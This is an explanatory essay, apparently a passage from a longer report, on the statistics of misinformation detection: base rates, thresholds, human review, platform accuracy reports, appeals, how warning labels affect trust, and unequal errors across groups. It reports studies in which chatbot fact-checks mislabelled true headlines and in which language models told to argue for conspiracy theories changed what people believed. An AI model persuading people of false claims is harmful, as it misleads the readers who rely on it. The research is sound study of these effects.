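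In Verma's test on new subjects, the word-count model's recall fell only from 98.8% to 95.0%, but its precision fell from 99.3% to 70.1%. The test had a smaller share of fakes and the model had a higher false-positive rate, but according to the formula, neither change alone would have pushed precision much below 94%. Something similar probably happened to two classifiers of whole websites that Xiao and Mayer describe. Both did much worse on the live web than in experiments, most likely because the mix of sites was different and most websites carry no news.

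A platform can raise the base rate by running a second detector on the posts the first one flagged. If the second had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 405,000 of the correct flags and only 39,800 of the wrong ones. Precision would rise to 91%, and recall would fall to 81%. However, two classifiers trained on similar data may rely on the same shortcut, so the second may repeat many of the first one's mistakes. A checker that looks up evidence is probably a better second stage than another text classifier.

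### How common misinformation is

The 0.5% base rate above is an assumption. Published estimates vary widely, and Bozarth and colleagues found rates from 2% to 40% for a single set of election tweets. The detector in the example would have a precision of 48% at a base rate of 2% and 97% at a base rate of 40%.

Those percentages also count only tweets that linked to a listed news site, which leaves out most of what a platform handles. If a tenth of all tweets had such a link and the rest contained no misinformation, misinformation would make up 0.2% to 4% of all tweets, and precision would be between 8% and 65%.

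The result also depends on whether researchers count posts, views or people. If 0.5% of posts are false but each gets ten times as many views as an ordinary post, misinformation makes up nearly 5% of views. If it made up only 0.5% of views, a person who looked at 100 posts a day would still have a 39% chance of seeing at least one false post each day, assuming that such posts reached everyone equally. The share of posts is the relevant figure for a detector that scores each post once, while the share of views or people is relevant to studies of exposure.

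A broader definition of misinformation also gives a higher figure, especially if it includes the accurate articles that Goel and colleagues found people using to promote misleading narratives.

Platforms publish prevalence estimates for some other kinds of content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%. Even these estimates depend on how reviewers label the content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11% in late 2025, apparently because Meta had changed its reviewers' training and procedures. Such changes could affect an estimate of misinformation even more.

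A platform can estimate its base rate by having people check a random sample of posts. If 0.5% of posts are false, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 50 false ones, and sampling error would usually leave the estimate between 0.36% and 0.64%. That is precise enough to set a threshold if the reviewers agree on what counts as false.

### When a score justifies action

A platform also has to decide how many wrong flags it will accept to catch one more false post. Let p be the probability that a post is misinformation, C_FP the cost of a wrong flag and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the post has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pC_FN. Flagging is better when

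pC_FN > (1 − p)C_FP, or p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold is 0.5 if a wrong flag and a miss are equally bad, and 0.9 if a wrong flag is nine times as bad as a miss.

Different responses need different thresholds because a wrong removal does more damage than a wrong label. The harm figures in the table are invented, and the figure for a miss is the harm that the action would have prevented.

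| Action | Cost of a wrong flag | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Demotion | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Removal | 36 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Removal of a dangerous fake cure | 36 | 144 | 0.20 |

The bridge post, with its score of 0.83, would qualify for a label or demotion but not for removal. However, these thresholds compare each action only with doing nothing. Demotion already prevents most of the harm that removal would, so under the same assumptions removal is better than demotion only when p is above 0.97.

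The last row gives a possible reason for removing health misinformation at a lower level of confidence. But when p is just above 0.20, nearly four of every five posts removed would be accurate, and some of them might be warnings about the fake cure. The formula doesn't settle whether that is acceptable, because someone has to decide how harmful each kind of error is, and people will disagree.

The rule also requires calibrated scores. Suppose a platform removes ten posts that each scored 0.9, but only six are false. Removing those six prevents 24 units of harm, while removing the other four causes 144. Singh and colleagues found that rewriting a story in a different style can produce this kind of overconfidence.

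A detector that is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set can be badly overconfident on a platform where few posts are false. With the same correction to the odds as in the example of rumours over time, a score of 0.83 from a balanced set corresponds to a probability of only 2.4% when the base rate is 0.5%. A post would need a score of about 0.9994 to have a 90% probability of being false. This correction fails when the signs of falsehood change, so the platform should also check recent posts in each band of scores. In Verma's test, the best possible threshold would have raised the word-count model's F1 on new subjects from 0.81 to 0.89, but a developer would have needed labelled articles on those subjects to find it.

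### Which decisions to leave to people

A detector can also abstain, which means leaving the decision to a person. Suppose a review costs r and always gives the right answer. Without a review, the best the platform can do is choose the cheaper of its two expected costs, pC_FN and (1 − p)C_FP. A review is worth its cost when both of these are greater than r, which is when

r/C_FN < p < 1 − r/C_FP.

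With the table's values for demotion and r = 0.6, the detector would leave posts below 0.20 alone, demote those above 0.90 and send the rest to a reviewer. The bridge post would go to a reviewer instead of being demoted automatically.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and a post can spread while it waits for them. Both problems make review less useful, so a narrower range of posts is worth sending. A post that more people will see can do more harm if it is false and inform more people if it is accurate, so C_FP and C_FN both rise with reach, while the work of reviewing the post stays the same. Reviewers should therefore start with widely seen posts that have uncertain scores.

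Platforms never have enough reviewers to check everything. At five minutes a post, one person could check 96 posts in an eight-hour day, so checking the 2.44 million flags in the example in a day would take more than 25,000 people, and a proper fact-check takes far longer than five minutes. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok's latest disclosure listed 3,738 moderators for the EU, who enforce all of its rules. The company removed about 104 million uploads there in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

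### What happened when YouTube had fewer reviewers

In spring 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers away from work. Normally, software flagged videos and reviewers decided what to do with them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of wrongly flagged videos each quarter. With fewer reviewers, the company chose to let the software remove many videos without review rather than remove less.

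YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. In effect, it treated misses in these areas as especially harmful and lowered the threshold for removal. It also reduced the harm from wrong removals by not giving strikes for videos removed without human review, unless it had very high confidence in the decision.

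Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and restored videos from about 41,000 to 161,000, according to The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore doubled from 25% to 50%. This is fairly good evidence that precision fell, as YouTube expected. However, the company had also put more people on appeals, and they may have judged them differently.

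Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) lists the main reasons for removal as child safety (3.8 million videos), spam (3.2 million) and nudity (1.7 million), so it isn't evidence about misinformation in particular. Software first detected 95% of the removed videos. That figure leaves out the harmful videos that nobody found, so it doesn't measure recall.

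### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

In January 2025, when Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme, it estimated that one or two of every ten removals, across all of its content rules, might have been mistakes.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It also puts wrong removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures reflect the same mistakes, but precision is measured against the number of removals, and the 0.1% against hundreds of billions of posts. A rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion posts. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

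Meta's method is sound in principle. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people recheck samples of the content the company acted on. Two people may review an item, with a third to settle disagreements. A random sample includes mistakes that nobody appealed, a big advantage over counting complaints. However, the reviewers apply Meta's own rules, so the result shows only whether Meta followed them.

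Overall precision can also be high when precision for one type of harm is low. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million pieces of another type of content with only 50%. Its overall precision would still be 91%. Meta therefore estimates wrong removals separately for each type of harm before adding them up. But readers can't tell from the global averages how accurate its decisions on misinformation are, especially since it labels or demotes most misinformation instead of removing it.

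### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports from the eight largest social media platforms. The figures again cover all content rules, not only those on misinformation.

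They don't state what share of the tested items broke the rules, but it is possible to work this out. As a share of all items, misses are π(1 − R) and wrong flags are πR(1 − P)/P, where P is precision. Together they make up all the errors, so

π = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P).

The last column applies this formula and assumes that each platform's three figures describe the same set of items.

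| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% at most |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% at most |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About three quarters |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
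| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |

YouTube's figures imply that its system caught 16 of the about 10,800 items per million that broke the rules. Its accuracy was still high, but a program that never flagged anything would have been practically as accurate. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its system missed nearly half of the content that broke the rules.

TikTok's figures have the opposite problem. If 96% of the items in its test broke the rules, a program that flagged items at random would have had a precision of 96%, only 1.6 points below TikTok's 97.6%. TikTok may have tested its system mainly on content that it had already removed or found suspicious. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items. They may be averages across countries, and averaging could distort some of the other rows too.

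Definitions also seem to change between reports. TikTok (2025) claimed an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, compared with 91.8% for the second half under the new format. The company may have measured something different, so the drop doesn't show that its moderation got worse. Facebook's 96% precision also isn't directly comparable with Meta's global figure of about 91%, because the first describes automated systems in the EU and the second also includes decisions by human reviewers.

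Even the number of actions is uncertain. Platforms must also send the EU a record of each decision, and these records should match the totals in their reports. For content other than ads, YouTube reported almost 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found only about 170,000 in the EU's database. Facebook's two totals were much closer, at 172 million and 184 million. The law also requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy figures by language, but only Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24 official EU languages.

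### Why successful appeals don't measure the error rate

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. Independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed.

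It would be a mistake to conclude that 30% or 52% of all moderation decisions are wrong, because people choose what to appeal. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly removed posts whose owners appeal, and b the same share for correctly removed posts. If every appeal gets the right answer, the share that succeeds is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

This is the precision formula with different letters. In each row below, 10% of removals are wrong.

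| Who appeals | Wrong removals appealed | Correct removals appealed | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with a good case | 10% | 1% | 53% |
| Everyone equally | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Mostly people who broke the rules | 2% | 10% | 2% |

The same error rate can therefore produce almost any rate of reversal on appeal. The people or programs that review appeals also make mistakes, so they uphold some wrong decisions and overturn some correct ones.

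YouTube's appeals data give only a wide range for its error rate. The 161,000 restored videos equal 1.4% of the quarter's removals. A similar number of appeals failed, and the owners of the other 11 million or so videos didn't appeal. If all the unappealed removals were correct, the error rate was 1.4%. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it was about 50%. The true rate was probably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from appeals alone. Many owners had little reason to appeal, since 42% of the removed videos had never been viewed.

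TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and restored almost 9 million, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. That is 4.4% of removals, so it can't be compared with the EU's 30%, which is a share of appeals.

Disputes can also reveal misses. Euronews (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent dispute bodies, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. This figure has the same weakness as the others because it covers only decisions that people cared enough to dispute.

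Random sampling avoids this problem, but measuring misses this way takes a very large sample. In the invented example, the 97.56 million unflagged posts contain 50,000 false ones, so a random sample of 10,000 would include only about five. A platform can find more of them with the same effort by sampling heavily just below the threshold and lightly elsewhere. It then has to weight the results to represent all posts. The sample still needs some posts with very low scores, because the detector can give a hoax a very low score.

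## What wrong and missing warnings do to belief and trust

The harm a detector's error does depends on what readers believe afterwards, so counting errors doesn't measure it. Suppose a reader sees the bridge hoax and an accurate newspaper report of a real collapse elsewhere. The platform may flag the hoax or miss it, and it may flag the report or leave it unflagged. Researchers have studied all four outcomes, mostly by showing people headlines in online surveys.

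### When a false post has a warning

Warnings on false posts usually work. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) reviewed the research and concluded that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false posts, either with no labels or with labels on a high proportion of the false posts.

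According to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), warning labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. The labels also worked on people with little trust in fact-checkers, but the reductions were smaller, at 12.9% and 16.7%. This matters because, according to MIT Sloan, American conservatives are more likely than others to see and share misinformation and less likely to trust fact-checking.

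Bluntly worded warnings seem to reduce belief in false headlines more. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) tested two tags in May 2017 on 2,994 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. "Rated false" lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines more than "Disputed", the tag Facebook used at the time. Neither tag measurably reduced how likely people said they were to share a headline.

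Some studies have found no benefit. *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* tested "disputed" tags on Donald Trump's false claims about the 2020 election. PsyPost's *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters* reports that Biden's voters barely reacted to the tags, since few of them believed the claims to begin with, while the tags may have increased belief among Trump's voters. Zhang found that Twitter-style labels had no direct effect on the credibility of a false post about immigration. These single studies don't outweigh 21 pooled experiments, but the average effect may be a poor predictor of how labels affect belief in a famous claim that people have already made up their minds about.

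### When a false post has no warning

A reader who knows that a platform labels false posts may take a missing label as a sign that a post is true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed with a mathematical model that this inference is partly reasonable. In a simple version, p is the reader's initial belief that a headline is true, and c is the chance that the platform would have labelled it if it were false. If the platform never labels a true headline, the probability that an unlabelled one is true is

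p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, this is 0.67. With c = 0.01 it is barely above 0.5, so a reader who knows that the platform catches very little should almost ignore a missing label.

In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For one group, six of the 12 false headlines had a "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" tag. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines had an average rating of 0.220 when no headlines had tags. In the group that saw tags, the average was 0.187 for tagged headlines and 0.229 for untagged false ones. Both effects are small, perhaps because many participants didn't notice the tags. Of the participants asked about untagged headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

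The second experiment put a large red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. Its 1,568 participants were all willing to share political content online and knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. The table shows how often they would consider sharing a headline.

| Headline | No stamps in use | "FALSE" stamps in use |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | 29.8% | 16.1% |
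| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The stamps still did more good than harm, cutting willingness to share from 29.8% to about 21%, averaged over all the false headlines. If both effects stayed the same size, a platform would have to stamp about 32% of its false headlines before sharing fell overall. Most platforms probably can't label that many, although the implied truth effect should also shrink as people learn how few posts anyone checks.

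Clayton and colleagues found no such effect of their tags on the perceived accuracy of untagged headlines, true or false. The two results can be reconciled. Clayton and colleagues ruled out only a large effect, and a rise of 0.009 would be hard to detect with about 3,000 people rating nine headlines each. The larger effect in the second experiment was on sharing, and that experiment used a much more obvious label and told participants explicitly what it meant.

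Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. When they stamped three quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", people became slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than they were when no headlines had stamps. But fact-checkers could verify only a small fraction of accurate posts, so a local newspaper's report of a real bridge collapse would probably have no stamp and might lose credibility.

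### When a true story has a warning

People also believe wrong warnings, which researchers call the tainted truth effect. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), later published in *PNAS*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants saw a fact-check by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, under every headline.

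The model called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, calling three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Belief in the four true headlines it called false was 12.75 percentage points lower than in a group that saw no fact-checks. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about was 9.12 points higher than in that group. Some readers may have taken an uncertain answer as mild support.

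Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't significantly change discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Fact-checks written by people, tested about a year later, raised it by 18 points. The human fact-checks gave a clear verdict on every headline, and participants didn't know that people had written them, so the comparison shows the value of accurate, definite answers rather than a preference for human ones.

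DeVerna told PsyPost (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*) that the version of ChatGPT in the study was outdated. Newer models are wrong less often, but their mistakes still persuade people. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) used GPT-5.1 with web search in two studies with 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about them and rated them again. The table gives the average change in trust.

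| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of true headlines correctly, so most people who asked about a true story came to trust it more. But a wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline by about as much as a correct one raised it. The researchers restricted each chatbot to either left-leaning or right-leaning news sources, plus fact-checking sites, and the lean of the sources made little difference to how far people followed it. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so part of each change may come from people thinking again or trying to give the expected answer.

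A warning system has less room for error than these chatbots, because it only lowers trust in posts and never directly raises trust in accurate ones. At a base rate of 0.5%, the hypothetical detector made 4.4 wrong flags for every correct one. If each flag lowered trust by as much as a "false" verdict did here, and all posts had equal audiences, readers would lose more than five times as much trust in accurate posts as in misinformation.

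Even a label about how an image was made can lower belief in the story that goes with it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. This is a drawback of labelling the image separately from the claim, which the Lavra case seemed to call for. A notice that the picture of the burning cathedral was made with AI might have led some readers to doubt the fire too. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI use made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible.

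### Do people trust AI verdicts less than human ones?

The evidence is mixed, but it gives platforms little reason to expect readers to discount an AI's mistakes. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne randomly assigned 2,049 people to see either no warnings or warnings attributed to AI, fact-checkers, other users or the platform. All four kinds of warning reduced trust in false information, and those attributed to AI reduced it slightly more than the others. AI warnings in Horne's study were especially effective among people with low trust in news organisations, according to He and colleagues. However, in an earlier study by Yaqub and colleagues (2020), which Horne cites, fact-checkers' labels discouraged sharing more than labels from AI, news media or the public.

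Chatbots can be more persuasive than labels because they explain themselves and answer objections. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received replies from a language model moved their ratings 0.35 towards the correct answer on average, compared with 0.10 in a control group. Chatbots can also persuade people of false claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. The model changed average belief substantially in both directions.

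*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to an AI adviser that is repeatedly wrong. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants, so this doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot more than a professional fact-checker.

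News readers rarely get such quick feedback. Someone who sees a wrong label on a report of a bridge collapse may never learn that the report was accurate, and so may keep trusting the platform and distrust the newspaper. The newspaper's staff and people who saw the bridge fall know the label is wrong, so they are more likely to lose trust in the platform or suspect censorship, as some users did after the Lavra fire.

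There is less direct evidence about how one mistaken flag affects trust in a platform. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, participants relied on labels even when the labels were wrong, but expected to lose trust in them if they found out about mistakes, even rare ones. People can misjudge how they would react, and the results from Jones and colleagues suggest that the reaction depends on whether people find out about the mistake.

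Telling people about a mistake can help repair the damage. In the conspiracy experiments, later corrections reversed the rise in belief that the model had caused. A platform could likewise notify everyone who saw a wrongly labelled post, instead of only removing the label and telling the person who posted it.

Relying on a checker may also do harm over time. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons, MIT News) reports that AI can make people worse at detecting fake news, and compares this to the way GPS has weakened people's navigation skills. The study followed 67 people for four weeks and reportedly found that they were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them. With so few participants, the size of any lasting effect is uncertain.

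### When warnings cast doubt on accurate news

A true story can lose credibility even if nobody flags it. Clayton and colleagues showed some participants a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on advice Facebook had put at the top of its News Feed. The warning lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Tags on individual headlines did not lower belief in true headlines, probably because people could see which headlines the tags applied to.

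*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two invented ones on a scale of 1 to 4. The table shows some of the American results, compared with the control group.

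| What people saw | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks focusing on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-checks focusing on the claim itself | −0.37 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No significant change |
| News about misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| The same kind of news, noting that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 |

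Both kinds of fact-check made Americans better at telling true claims from false ones. In Poland, the claim-focused fact-checks also reduced belief in true claims, and ordinary news about misinformation made people worse at telling the difference. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant. Most of the posts didn't change people's trust in journalists, scientists, social media or other institutions. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both the benefits and the added doubt had disappeared. Constant exposure to warnings might have a more lasting effect, but a test with two posts can't show whether it does.

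An *Author Correction* (2024) added funding from Meta to Hoes and colleagues' declaration of competing interests. Meta has an interest in research on fact-checking, although the study's results don't clearly count for or against the practice.

### Is trust in reliable news worth more?

The American results can be used to work out when the added doubt costs more than it gains. Let π be the share of false claims among those a person sees, G the fall in belief in false claims and L the fall in belief in true ones. If both kinds of change matter equally, the benefit is larger only when

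πG > (1 − π)L, or π > L / (G + L).

For the fact-checks that focused on who made the claim, false claims would have to make up more than 23% of what people see. For ordinary news about misinformation, the figure is 47%. Most estimates of how much misinformation people encounter are far lower.

The researchers Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue more generally that where misinformation is rare, raising trust in reliable news does more good than reducing belief in misinformation. Suppose someone sees 1,000 news stories, of which 20 are false, and believes 30% of the false ones and 60% of the true ones. A perfect warning system would prevent six false beliefs, while raising belief in the true stories by one percentage point would add almost ten true beliefs.

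Research on how people judge news supports part of this argument. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which combines results from many earlier studies, found that people are generally more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. This bias towards scepticism was about twice as strong when headlines came with pictures, as they usually do on social media. Results from He and colleagues suggest that a tool can reduce this doubt, because a correct verdict raised trust in true headlines by about one point out of five.

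The calculation uses an average, but a warning system may be much more useful for the people who see the most misinformation. It also treats all beliefs as equally important, but one person's belief in a dangerous fake cure could do more harm than mild doubt about hundreds of ordinary stories. Goel and colleagues found that people also use accurate articles to promote misleading narratives, so more trust in reliable outlets could make those narratives more convincing.

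It is also hard to raise trust only in accurate news. A campaign to increase trust in news could also raise belief in false stories, just as a general warning lowers belief in true ones. These effects are a good reason to avoid vague warnings and to count lost trust in accurate posts as a harm, but a much weaker reason to give up specific labels that are nearly always correct.

### Surveys and real feeds

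Almost all these effects come from surveys, in which people have to look at every headline and usually answer a question about it. On a real feed, they may scroll past a label without noticing it. Pennycook and colleagues cite research showing that headlines people say they would share do get more shares on Twitter, so survey answers are still informative about sharing. But a label may not reduce actual sharing by the same percentage as in a survey.

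According to Meta figures reported by Maldita.es, at least 53% of European users who were about to share a post on Facebook or Instagram decided not to after seeing a fact-checker's warning, as did 59% in Spain. Without a control group, the figures can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway, or were put off by the extra step a pop-up adds rather than by what it said. The figures also cover only people who had already tried to share a post, so they can't show how the warnings affected what other readers believed.

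A similar problem affects figures on clicks. In Quartz's *The risk of putting warning labels on election misinformation*, Rand points out that people click on few posts in Facebook's feed, so a click rate of only 5% on labelled misinformation doesn't necessarily mean the labels worked. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* cites a study of Twitter by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman, who found that labels didn't change how people interacted with posts overall, although well-explained labels could reduce interaction.

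Platforms could get a much better answer by withholding warnings from a small random group of users and comparing what those users share with what everyone else shares. They could also notify a random group of users when they correct a mistaken label, then give them a short survey about their trust in the platform and in the publisher. Rand told Quartz that platforms should evaluate their warnings and publish the results credibly.

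## Whose speech the errors fall on, and the risk of censorship

When a system wrongly flags a post, its author loses readers and credibility. A missed falsehood hurts the people who believe it or the people it describes. These harms are harder to accept when they fall mostly on particular groups, and *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) explains how this can happen.

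"Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems" starts from informational justice, Kay Mathiesen's term for fairness to people as authors of information, as its readers and as the people it describes. The paper adds a fourth role, people who supply evidence, such as a user who reports a post or a fact-checker who investigates it. One person can have several roles. If someone writes about their own immigrant community, wrongly labeling the story false harms them both as its author and as a member of the group it describes.

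### Who loses at each stage

Neumann and colleagues divide detection into three stages and propose comparing error rates between groups at each one.

| Stage | What can go wrong for a group | Who is harmed | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing claims to check | The system passes over false claims that matter to the group | Readers, people the claims describe, users whose reports it ignores | False-negative rates |
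| Finding evidence | The search misses relevant pages or returns misleading ones | Readers, people the claims describe, reliable sources it leaves out | Recall and precision of the search |
| Giving a verdict | The system flags accurate posts | Authors, and readers who lose the information | False-positive rates |
| Giving a verdict | The system passes false posts | Readers, people the claims describe | False-negative rates |

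Developers often define a claim as worth checking if it interests the general public. A false message telling Ukrainian families in Portugal that their residence permits expire next week would then rank below gossip about a footballer. If the system selects the message, it may search for evidence only on trusted sites, which may never have covered the subject.

Gaps at each stage can combine into a larger one. Suppose a system selects 80% of the false claims that matter to a majority, finds good evidence for 80% of those, and gives the right verdict on 90% of the claims with good evidence. It catches 58% overall. If the figures for a minority are 50%, 60% and 80%, it catches only 24%.

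Neumann and colleagues offer a framework but don't measure how large such gaps are in practice. Their closest evidence comes from hate-speech detection, where earlier researchers found that classifiers disproportionately mislabelled tweets in African American English as toxic. Neumann and colleagues also warn that an audit needs to know who belongs to which group, and that guessing someone's gender, for example, can itself do harm.

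### Equal accuracy can hide unequal errors

A platform can't check for unfairness by comparing overall accuracy. In this invented example, each group writes 1,000 posts, of which 100 are false.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Accurate posts flagged | 80 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 8.9% | 2.2% |

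The detector is equally accurate for both groups, and half of its flags are right in each. But it is four times as likely to flag an accurate post from group A as one from group B, which gives group A's authors reason to complain of censorship. It also leaves four times as many false posts from group B in circulation, so group B's readers have reason to complain of neglect.

The misinfo-general model wrongly flagged articles from reliable right-leaning publishers about three times as often as those from reliable centrist ones, and it did worse on publishers with little training data.

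### Can neutral rules penalise one side more?

American conservatives have long cited their higher rate of suspensions as proof of bias. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this inference with 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend accounts that had shared #Trump2020 as accounts that had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020, according to The Hill's *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias*. But the Trump supporters had also shared significantly more links to low-quality news sites, and their accounts were more likely to be bots.

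Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the result depends on who decides what counts as misinformation. Fact-checkers and academics may lean left, so Mosleh and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and then from Republicans alone. Trump supporters still shared more links to low-rated sites. The researchers found similar patterns in other data from Twitter, Facebook and surveys, which covered 16 countries.

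This is a good reply to the charge that liberal experts invented the difference, but people rated whole sites, so the analysis didn't establish whether each shared article was false. People may also distrust a site just because they have never heard of it, which would lower the ratings of small publishers. The study shows that neutral rules could produce unequal suspensions, but it doesn't prove that Twitter's rules were neutral.

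*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) used Community Notes on X instead of site ratings. A note appears on X only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The study covered 218,382 proposed notes in English from January 2023 to June 2024.

| | Democrats' posts | Republicans' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
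| Proposed notes rated helpful | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Share of helpful notes | 30% | 70% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many notes rated helpful as Democrats' posts. The gap was wider among notes that had won support from both sides, whereas we would expect it to be narrower if partisan Democrats had caused it by proposing notes on their opponents' posts. Republicans didn't write more posts, either. However, the researchers compared numbers of posts, not views. If Republicans' posts reached more people, they would probably attract more notes, although this wouldn't easily explain why a larger share of those notes were rated helpful.

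An equal number of sanctions is a poor test of fairness because the base rate of misinformation can differ between sides. Suppose two sides write 10,000 posts each, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% for both.

| | Side with 2% false posts | Side with 8% false posts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 160 | 640 |
| Wrong flags | 196 | 184 |
| All flags | 356 | 824 |
| Precision | 45% | 78% |

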